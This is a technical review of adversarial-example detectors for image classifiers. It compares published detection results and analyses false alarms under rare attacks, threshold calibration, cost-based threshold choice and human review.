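For PGD at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, Yue and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.668 for MSP on ResNet-18, while Kalita and Singh found an average of 0.023. On ResNet-50, Yue and colleagues' unreversed figure of 0.020 almost matches that average, so only the ResNet-18 result is hard to explain.

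Score direction can't explain the difference between 0.023 and 0.668, because reversing 0.023 gives 0.977.

The attack settings also look the same, since both groups took ten steps of 2/255. Kalita and Singh began from a random point, as PGD normally does. Yue and colleagues raised the attack's success rate on ResNet-18 only from 80.7% to 85.1% by using 100 steps.

The treatment of failed attacks differs, but this should push the figures in the opposite direction. Kalita and Singh kept failed attacks, which usually have low confidence, so including them should raise MSP's AUROC. In any case, almost no attacks failed at this size on the four networks for which they reported success rates.

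The remaining possible explanation for the gap is a difference between the networks. Kalita and Singh used 14 publicly released networks, and Yue and colleagues trained their own by standard methods. Normal variation between networks seems too small to explain the gap. An AUROC can't be negative, so an average of 0.023 over 14 networks means that none of them could have averaged more than about 0.33.

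Other results suggest that something was unusual about the ResNet-18 or the images made to attack it:

- PGD at this size normally fools an undefended CIFAR-10 network almost every time. Here it failed on nearly a fifth of the images, and ten times as many steps barely helped.
- The Mahalanobis score was close to guessing, at 0.539, but reached 0.977 on ResNet-50 and averaged 0.875 in the tests by Kalita and Singh.
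- The reconstruction detector looks at the image and not at the classifier. It detected FGSM and PGD perfectly on ResNet-18 but scored only 0.639 and 0.552 on ResNet-50. FGSM moves every pixel value by the same amount whichever network it attacks, so such a large difference is surprising.

An accidental difference in how the software scaled or clipped clean and attacked images could produce a perfect reconstruction score, and it might also weaken the attack. This is a guess, and the two papers don't settle it. The ResNet-50 figure seems a better guide to how MSP behaves under PGD, because it agrees with the results from 14 other networks. If the ResNet-18 images contain such an artefact, MSIS may have benefited from it too, so its ResNet-50 results are also safer to rely on.

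### SHAP detectors and the missing confidence baseline

Two other studies found that map detectors beat their rivals, but neither included a plain confidence score among them.

*Using Explainability To Detect Adversarial Examples* (Amosy, 2019) introduced EXAID, which trains a small detector for each class to classify SHAP maps as plausible or implausible explanations for that class. The normal training examples are maps of correctly classified images. The abnormal examples, which don't require an attack, are maps of misclassified images and maps that explain the wrong class, such as a map for "dog" computed on a picture of a car. A second version also trains on maps of images attacked with FGSM.

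Amosy tested both versions on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of house numbers from street photographs, with attack sizes spanning three orders of magnitude. Against small attacks, EXAID typically raised the AUROC from about 0.70 to more than 0.90. Against large attacks, it performed about as well as the best alternatives, though two of those alternatives did slightly better on SVHN.

The Mahalanobis score and LID measure whether an image's hidden-layer activations look normal. Amosy ran each with and without training on attacks, giving four baselines. The fifth, adaptive noise reduction (ANR), measures how smoothing the image and reducing its colour levels affect its classification. ANR therefore uses the classifier's output, but none of the five uses MSP, margin or entropy. EXAID's lead on small attacks is evidence that explanation maps can beat hidden-layer distances there, but it doesn't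 show whether they beat confidence.

A SHAP map may contain the confidence score. SHAP values add up to the difference between the model's output for an image and its average output, so a detector that receives the whole map could recover the class's score by adding up the map's values. Giving a second detector only that total would show how much of EXAID's success depends on where in the image the contributions are.

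#### Health records and chest X-rays

Watson and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Attack-agnostic Adversarial Detection on Medical Data Using Explainable Machine Learning*, used SHAP to detect attacks on three medical classifiers. One predicts death from MIMIC-III hospital records, another predicts high blood pressure from Henan-Renmin records, and the third identifies enlarged hearts in chest X-rays. Watson and Al Moubayed attacked the records with LAVA, a method designed for health records, and the X-rays with PGD and Carlini-Wagner.

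SHAP-MLP and SHAP-Conv are neural networks trained on explanation maps of clean and attacked inputs. SHAP-AE and SHAP-VAE are autoencoders that learn to reconstruct clean maps, and a support vector machine then decides whether the reconstruction error is too large. The baselines were ML-LOO and kernel density, which measures how typical an input's last-hidden-layer features are.

The table gives accuracy on balanced sets of clean and attacked inputs. The X-ray columns list results on Carlini-Wagner images first and PGD images second.

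| Detector | MIMIC-III | Henan-Renmin | X-rays, same attack in training | X-rays, other attack in training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SHAP-MLP | 77% | 81% | 100% / 99% | 58% / 46% |
| SHAP-Conv | – | – | 100% / 100% | 55% / 65% |
| SHAP-AE | 65% | 53% | 79% / 79% | 77% / 79% |
| SHAP-VAE | 66% | 53% | 85% / 88% | 86% / 88% |
| Kernel density | 67% | 67% | 84% / 83% | 72% / 66% |
| ML-LOO | – | – | 71% / 78% | 71% / 71% |

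The detectors trained directly on attacked maps were nearly perfect on X-rays when the attack was in their training data, but little better than chance when it wasn't. SHAP-VAE was less accurate than they were on familiar attacks but much more accurate on unfamiliar ones. On health records, however, both autoencoders did worse than kernel density, and on the Henan-Renmin records they were barely better than chance.

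Watson and Al Moubayed suggest that LAVA is harder to detect because it makes smaller changes to the SHAP values, but they don't compare attack sizes or report a false positive rate. In their X-ray tests, images of patients with an enlarged heart made up 40% of those the autoencoders misclassified but 29% of the dataset, so a detector error was about 1.6 times as likely for these patients as for others.

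### Which attack sizes favour maps?

The clearest evidence comes from BIM attacks, which Bhusal and colleagues tested at four sizes. At a fixed FPR, which kind of detector is more sensitive depends on the size of the attack. The table gives sensitivity at a nominal FPR of 5%. "Softmax change" is the same noise test as in the earlier table.

| ℓ∞ size of BIM attack | MNIST, softmax change | MNIST, map spread | ImageNet ResNet-50, softmax change | ImageNet ResNet-50, PASA |
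|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 8/255 | 52.0% | 6.9% | 58.1% | 16.3% |
| 16/255 | 39.5% | 37.3% | 48.5% | 37.9% |
| 32/255 | 28.2% | 65.0% | 27.5% | 57.4% |
| 64/255 | 9.3% | 86.8% | 7.7% | 59.9% |

On both datasets, the detector that uses only the softmax output is better for small attacks, and the detector that uses an explanation map overtakes it between 16/255 and 32/255. Only the MNIST columns compare one signal with the other, because on ImageNet PASA also uses changes in the logits. Map spread alone caught less than 4% of BIM attacks on ImageNet at any size.

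Results from other detectors weaken the case for explanation maps. Feature squeezing, which also compares softmax outputs, caught between 74% and 87% of the MNIST attacks and did worse than map spread only at a perturbation size of 64/255. At the largest sizes, detection may need neither model confidence nor maps. MagNet, which checks how well an autoencoder can rebuild the image, had an AUROC of 0.95 against PGD at 64/255 on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, close to PASA's 0.98.

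Every detector in the PASA study failed against very small attacks. Against an ℓ2 PGD attack of size 0.25 on the same network, PASA had an AUROC of 0.59, U-LOO had 0.52, and the noise test had 0.38, which would become 0.62 if its scores were reversed. Bhusal and colleagues think Integrated Gradients may not capture such subtle changes.

This seems to contradict Amosy, who found that maps were most useful against small attacks. But EXAID learns what a whole map should look like for each class, while U-LOO reduces the map to one number and PASA measures how much noise changes it. EXAID was also compared with different detectors. A trained map detector may well beat confidence on small attacks, but nobody has shown this in these studies.

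The evidence for explanation maps is therefore strongest for ℓ∞ attacks of 16/255 or more, and mainly when a detector combines the maps with changes in the prediction. For smaller perturbations, a softmax detector often does as well or better if it is correctly set to flag either high or low confidence. The number of attack steps can matter as much as the perturbation size. On the ImageNet ResNet-50 at 8/255, PASA had an AUROC of 0.97 against PGD with 40 steps but 0.37 against BIM with ten, although the two attacks are nearly the same method.

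### Computing cost

Explanation maps take a lot of computation because most methods run the classifier many times for each image. Two of the studies timed their detectors, but they used different hardware. The figures are in milliseconds per image.

| Detector | Signal | Bhusal and colleagues | Yue and colleagues |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| MSP | confidence | – | about 0.1 |
| MSIS | prediction change | – | 4.1 |
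| Softmax change under noise | prediction change | 5.1 | – |
| Feature squeezing | prediction change | 8.5 | – |
| PASA | prediction and map change | 15.6 | 47.3 |
| U-LOO | map spread | 54.0 | – |

PASA took three times as long as the noise test in one study and about 12 times as long as MSIS in the other. It computes two Integrated Gradients maps per image, and each map averages many gradients. It also needs access to the network's internals, whereas MSIS can work with a service that returns only probabilities.

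MSIS could probably be faster. Yue and colleagues count about 80 runs of the classifier, but both temperatures can use the same 40 noisy copies, so 41 runs should be enough. That would still be far slower than MSP, which is available as soon as the classifier has made its prediction.

SHAP can be slower still. Amosy had to rewrite the standard software to run on a graphics processor before it could handle whole datasets. Watson and Al Moubayed used GradientSHAP, a faster approximation, and considered ML-LOO impractical for large X-rays because it removes one feature at a time.

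An explanation map that is slow to compute also slows down an attacker who wants to imitate it, which could be a reason to use one. Bhusal and colleagues measured this slowdown using PGD with an ℓ∞ size of 0.1 on CIFAR-10, and every version of the attack still fooled the classifier.

| What the attacker imitates | Seconds per image | PASA's AUROC |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing (ordinary PGD) | 0.065 | 0.98 |
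| Clean logits | 0.32 | 0.76 |
| Clean map | 26.2 | 0.75 |
| Both | 28.3 | 0.69 |

Imitating the explanation map makes the attack about 400 times slower. Imitating the logits takes a third of a second and does almost as much damage, so an attacker who is short of time doesn't need to imitate the map.

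## What false alarms cost when attacks are rare

Suppose a service receives 10,000 images, and attackers have altered 10 of them. The radiology detector in *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* had an average sensitivity of 94.8% and a false positive rate of 3.0%. At those rates it would catch 9 or 10 of the attacks and flag about 300 of the 9,990 clean images, so about 3% of its alarms would be real. Zhang and colleagues' detector, D_Adv, caught every attack on CIFAR-10 with a declared budget of 0.1, but its false positive rate was 29.5%. It would raise 10 real alarms and about 2,950 false ones, so about 0.3% of its alarms would be real.

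The share of alarms that are real is called precision. If p is the attack rate, then

precision = p · TPR / (p · TPR + (1 − p) · FPR)

Dividing real alarms by false ones gives a simpler version:

real alarms / false alarms = p/(1 − p) × TPR/FPR

The detector determines only the ratio of TPR to FPR, which is 31.6 for the radiology figures. With 999 clean images for every attack, that ratio gives about 32 false alarms for each true alarm. For half the alarms to be true, the TPR would have to be 999 times the FPR, so even a detector that catches every attack would need an FPR of about 0.1%.

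The table adds feature squeezing on MNIST at its stricter threshold.

| Attack rate | TPR 94.8%, FPR 3.0% | TPR 100%, FPR 29.5% | TPR 78.75%, FPR 0.40% |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 96.9% | 77.2% | 99.5% |
| 1% | 24.2% | 3.3% | 66.5% |
| 0.1% | 3.1% | 0.3% | 16.5% |
| 0.01% | 0.3% | 0.03% | 1.9% |

The detector in the last column misses a fifth of the attacks, but its alarms are by far the most likely to be real. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives a hypothetical example of the same trade-off. A defence that stops 90% of attacks and wrongly interrupts 1% of harmless interactions has a precision of 47.6% when 1% of interactions are attacks. If attacks become ten times rarer, the defence needs an FPR of 0.1% to keep its precision about the same.

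An operator could also require two detectors to agree before raising an alarm. If two detectors each had the radiology figures and made independent errors, together they would catch 90% of attacks with an FPR of 0.09%, and about half their alarms would be real. But their errors are unlikely to be independent, because many detectors tend to flag the same clean images, those with small margins.

### Why test results look better

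On a test set where half the images are attacked, the radiology figures give an accuracy of 95.9%. On the 10,000 images above, accuracy rises to 97.0%, even though 97% of the alarms are false.

AUROC doesn't show how false alarms add up when attacks are rare, because it measures how well a detector ranks attacked inputs above clean ones, regardless of how common each is. *Adversarial Example Detection in Deployed Tree Ensembles* (2022) varied the ratio of clean to attacked inputs from 1:1 to 10:1, and the AUROC stayed fairly stable on every dataset.

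Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, measured the effect of rare attacks on a different kind of detector, which examines AI agents' tool calls for signs of hijacking. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879, but at a 2% attack rate its precision was 0.076, or 12.2 false alerts for every true one. Changing only the proportion of clean sessions that were hard to tell from attacks moved its precision between 0.039 and 0.117. In the eleven earlier evaluations they audited, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets, and none of the evaluations varied the proportion.

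A low attack rate can also change which detector looks best. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compared detectors of AI-generated images and found that, if 1% of images were generated, AIDE-ProGAN would have a precision of 0.57 and an ensemble only 0.13. The ensemble's false positive rate was 9.4 times AIDE-ProGAN's.

Stefan Axelsson made the same argument about network intrusion detection in 2000, and *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) finds that researchers still don't clearly understand how low a false alarm rate has to be. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends reporting precision and sensitivity, computing AUROC only over false positive rates that an operator could tolerate, and discussing the workload that false positives create. It also warns that precision is misleading if the test set contains too many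 attacks.

### Setting a threshold from clean images

As with feature squeezing, a defender can set the threshold using only clean images, so that a chosen share of them score above it.

*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) does this for a vision-language model, which takes both images and text. Its detector, SAEgis, uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses the model's internal activity as a large set of features, few of which are active at once. SAEgis picks the 256 features that respond most to attacked images compared with clean ones, then counts how many of them an incoming image activates. It sets the threshold at the 98th percentile of that count on 100 clean images, for a target false positive rate of 2%. SAEgis needs examples of attacks to choose the features but not to set the threshold.

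The paper states that this threshold flags at most 2% of clean images, which is true of the 100 images used to set it but not necessarily of new ones. If the threshold is the 98th-lowest of those 100 scores, the score of a new clean image from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the combined ranking, and three of those places are above the threshold. The expected false positive rate is therefore 3/101, or about 3%.

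Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, use a rule that corrects for this. With n clean images and a target FPR of α, the threshold is the k-th lowest score, where

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. For 100 images and a 2% target, k is 99 and the expected FPR is 2/101, just under 2%.

This controls the average false positive rate over many possible calibration sets, but a single set can give a higher rate. When Yun and colleagues aimed for 5% using 100 calibration images, the rate on other clean images averaged 5.25% with a standard deviation of 2.00 points, and about one set in twenty gave more than 8.32%. With 2,500 images, the standard deviation was 0.25 points.

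When attacks are rare, the target false positive rate (FPR) must be very low, and a lower target requires more clean images. The threshold rule can't guarantee an FPR of 0.1% with fewer than 999 of them. With only 100, it sets the threshold at infinity, so the detector never flags anything.

### When the clean images change

The expected false alarm rate holds only if future clean images resemble those used for calibration. Yun and colleagues set a 5% threshold on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, then made non-adversarial changes to other clean images.

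| Change to clean images | FPR with the old threshold | FPR after recalibration |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pixelation | 78.8% | 4.9% |
| Gaussian noise | 35.0% | 5.2% |
| Gaussian blur | 6.5% | 5.0% |
| Brightness | 5.2% | 5.4% |
| Contrast | 4.7% | 4.5% |

If all the clean images in the earlier example became pixelated, false alarms would rise from about 500 to about 7,870. Some detectors are less sensitive to noise. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) reports an accuracy of 96.43% and a precision of 0.97 for its detector on images with Gaussian noise.

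SAEgis had similar trouble when its features and threshold came from one dataset and its test images from another. Each test set had 100 clean and 100 attacked images, so the published precision and sensitivity determine the FPR. In one test, the strongest version was set up on medical images and tested on everyday ones. It had a sensitivity of 100% and a precision of 81.9%, so it must have flagged about 22 of the 100 clean images, 11 times its target. A simpler detector in the same study, which compared the model's internal activity with averages for clean and attacked images, flagged every clean image in two tests.

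The false positive rate also depended on the attack examples used to choose the features. When the single-layer version of SAEgis moved from everyday images to medical ones, it flagged about 41% of clean images if its features had been chosen using one attack, and about 1% of the same images if they had been chosen using another.

Recalibration restored the intended false positive rate in all five tests by Yun and colleagues, but it requires images that the defender knows to be clean. Recent traffic may contain attacks. A few attacks in the calibration set would hardly matter with a 5% target, but if the target and the attack rate are both 0.1%, the highest scores could all belong to attacks, and the new threshold would then miss them.

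### The accuracy of classifier and detector together

Clean and attacked inputs count as successes on different terms, so the combined accuracy depends on the attack rate p:

A = (1 − p) · P(correct and not flagged, given clean) + p · P(correct or flagged, given attacked)

It is tempting to estimate the last term from the two components' separate results. If R is the share of attacked inputs that the classifier still labels correctly, and the detector's decisions are independent of the classifier's, then

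P(correct or flagged, given attacked) = TPR + (1 − TPR) · R

Yun and colleagues tested this estimate with their own detector, which combines two scores. The layer score measures how well the network's last hidden layer predicts its earlier ones, and the output score, which includes entropy, measures how much the output changes when the image is slightly transformed. As attacks grew larger, detection with the layer score generally improved, while detection with the output score often got worse.

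An adversarially trained classifier still labelled 55.88% of attacked images correctly. When run on this classifier, the detector flagged 73.03% of all attacked images, including failed attacks. The formula therefore predicts a combined accuracy of 88.1%, but the measured accuracy was 83.1%.

The reported totals account for the five-point difference. The detector raised the share of successes from 55.88% to 83.08%, so 27.20% of attacked images were both mislabelled and flagged. Subtraction gives the rest of the table.

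| | Label still correct | Label wrong | All attacked images |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Share of attacked images | 55.88% | 44.12% | 100% |
| Flagged, as a share of attacked images | 45.83% | 27.20% | 73.03% |
| Flagged, within the group | 82% | 62% | 73% |

The detector was more likely to flag failed attacks than successful ones, and flagging a failed attack doesn't improve the combined accuracy. It caught 62% of the successful attacks, rather than 73%.

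The attacks in this test were also designed to evade the detector, which may explain the pattern. On a vulnerable image, an attack may be able to change the label while keeping the suspicion score low. On a resistant image, repeated attempts to change the label may raise the score without succeeding. Yun and colleagues attribute the gap to dependence between the two components but don't test this explanation.

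For two less robust classifiers, the formula instead underestimated the combined accuracy. It predicted 74.0% and 68.3%, but the measured accuracies were 77.4% and 74.6%, because the detector flagged successful attacks more often than failed ones. The formula can therefore be too high or too low, and only a joint test can show which.

Even a good detector can lower overall accuracy when attacks are rare. Without a detector, an ordinary classifier in the same study labelled 92.49% of clean images and 25.75% of FGSM images correctly. With a detector set to an FPR of 1%, the combined accuracy was 91.77% on clean images and 71.43% on FGSM images. If 0.1% of inputs are attacks, adding the detector reduces overall accuracy from 92.42% to 91.75%. The detector improves overall accuracy only when attacks exceed about 1.6% of inputs.

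For a defender who doesn't know the attack rate, Yun and colleagues suggest choosing the threshold that maximises the product of the clean and attacked accuracies. This product is a lower bound on the combined accuracy, but a loose one. The combined accuracy is a weighted average of the two, so it can't fall below the smaller of them, which is a tighter bound. In the FGSM test, maximising the product leads to an FPR of 10%, where the worst-case accuracy is 84.6%, compared with 88.5% at an FPR of 5%.

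### Choosing a threshold by cost

Combined accuracy treats a missed attack and a refused clean image as equally bad, which is rarely true. Let M be the cost of missing an attack, beyond what it would cost to handle the attack if the detector caught it, and let F be the cost of refusing a clean input. The expected cost per input is

cost = p · (1 − TPR) · M + (1 − p) · FPR · F

Lowering the threshold is worthwhile if catching the extra attacks saves more than the extra refusals cost:

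p · ΔTPR · M > (1 − p) · ΔFPR · F

Rearranging gives the rule:

ΔTPR/ΔFPR > (1 − p)/p × F/M

The defender should keep lowering the threshold as long as this inequality holds. The left side is the slope of the ROC curve, which usually gets flatter as the FPR rises, so there is normally a stopping point. Equivalently, the detector should flag an input if its probability of being an attack, given its score, exceeds F/(F + M). If a missed attack is as bad as 1,000 refusals, an input with a 0.2% chance of being an attack is worth flagging.

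The next table applies the cost formula to the 10,000 images with 10 attacks, assuming a service can choose among the three operating points in the first table. One unit is the cost of refusing one clean image.

| Cost of a missed attack | No detector | TPR 78.75%, FPR 0.40% | TPR 94.8%, FPR 3.0% | TPR 100%, FPR 29.5% |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 20 | 44 | 301 | 2,947 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 252 | 352 | 2,947 |
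| 1,000 | 10,000 | 2,165 | 820 | 2,947 |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 21,290 | 5,500 | 2,947 |

Each option has the lowest total loss in one row. A precision of 3% can therefore be acceptable if missed attacks are harmful enough. The fourth option prevents about half an attack more than the third but refuses about 2,650 more clean images, so it is worthwhile only if a missed attack does more harm than about 5,100 such refusals.

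The harm from a refusal depends on what happens next. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* gives the example of a callback before a high-value transfer, where more false alarms may be justified than when an alarm blocks routine calls. It also suggests checking only high-value decisions, which can raise the proportion of attacks among the inputs the detector checks.

Zhang and colleagues argue that a self-driving car can handle unnecessary refusals by making a safe stop, but this seems optimistic for a detector that checks every frame. At ten frames per second, an FPR of 3% would mean a false alarm about every three seconds if errors were independent between frames. In practice the false alarms would probably come in clusters, but a car could still hardly stop for each cluster.

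The formula also gives every refusal the same weight, which is no longer accurate when reviewers run out of time. If a team can check only 30 images out of every 10,000, the FPR has to stay below about 0.3%, even if the formula gives a higher rate.

### What a human reviewer can see

Human review works best when the reviewer only has to judge the content. A moderator can recognise a banned picture without noticing that someone has altered its pixels. But deciding whether an alarm is real is harder when the perturbation is small, because the reviewer may not see it.

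Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, tested whether people can spot attacks. They recruited 330 people online and showed each of them 50 photographs of birds in ten sets of five. Each set had one clean image and four versions of it, attacked at ℓ∞ sizes of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. For each image, participants said whether someone had perturbed it.

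They correctly identified more than 80% of the images attacked at 8/255 and more than half of those at 4/255, but almost always missed the smallest perturbations. Redgrave and Czajka conclude that small attacks pose the greater risk where human operators could notice something wrong. A reviewer looking for visible signs of tampering would probably dismiss a correct alarm about a small attack.

The conditions favoured the participants, who had seen examples of clean and perturbed images beforehand and were tested on 50 images, 40 of which were perturbed. A reviewer who sees one real attack among 32 false alarms has much less reason to expect an attack and may be quicker to dismiss the real one.

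### Evidence from deployed systems

A search found no field measurements of false-positive rates for deployed detectors of adversarial images, or of how often attacks occur. The closest evidence comes from phishing, where criminals build web pages that imitate trusted sites. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) describes a study of a working phishing-page detector. The study found small traces of adversarial inputs, none of which used published attacks.

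*Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) uses 100 real phishing pages that got past a commercial detector. Some had blurry logos or strange background patterns. According to the paper, researchers would need access to the detector to be certain why the pages evaded it, and would have to ask the attackers to be certain what they intended. The collection contains only pages that got through, so it can't be used to work out how many phishing pages the detector caught or how many harmless pages it blocked.

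The attack rate in the cost formula is therefore a guess for most image services. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* recommends reporting precision over a plausible range of attack rates, and thresholds need to be compared over such a range too. If a missed attack counts as much as 1,000 refusals, the radiology operating point has the lowest total cost of the three at an attack rate of 0.1%. At 0.01%, feature squeezing's stricter threshold has a lower total, at about 252 units per 10,000 images instead of 352.
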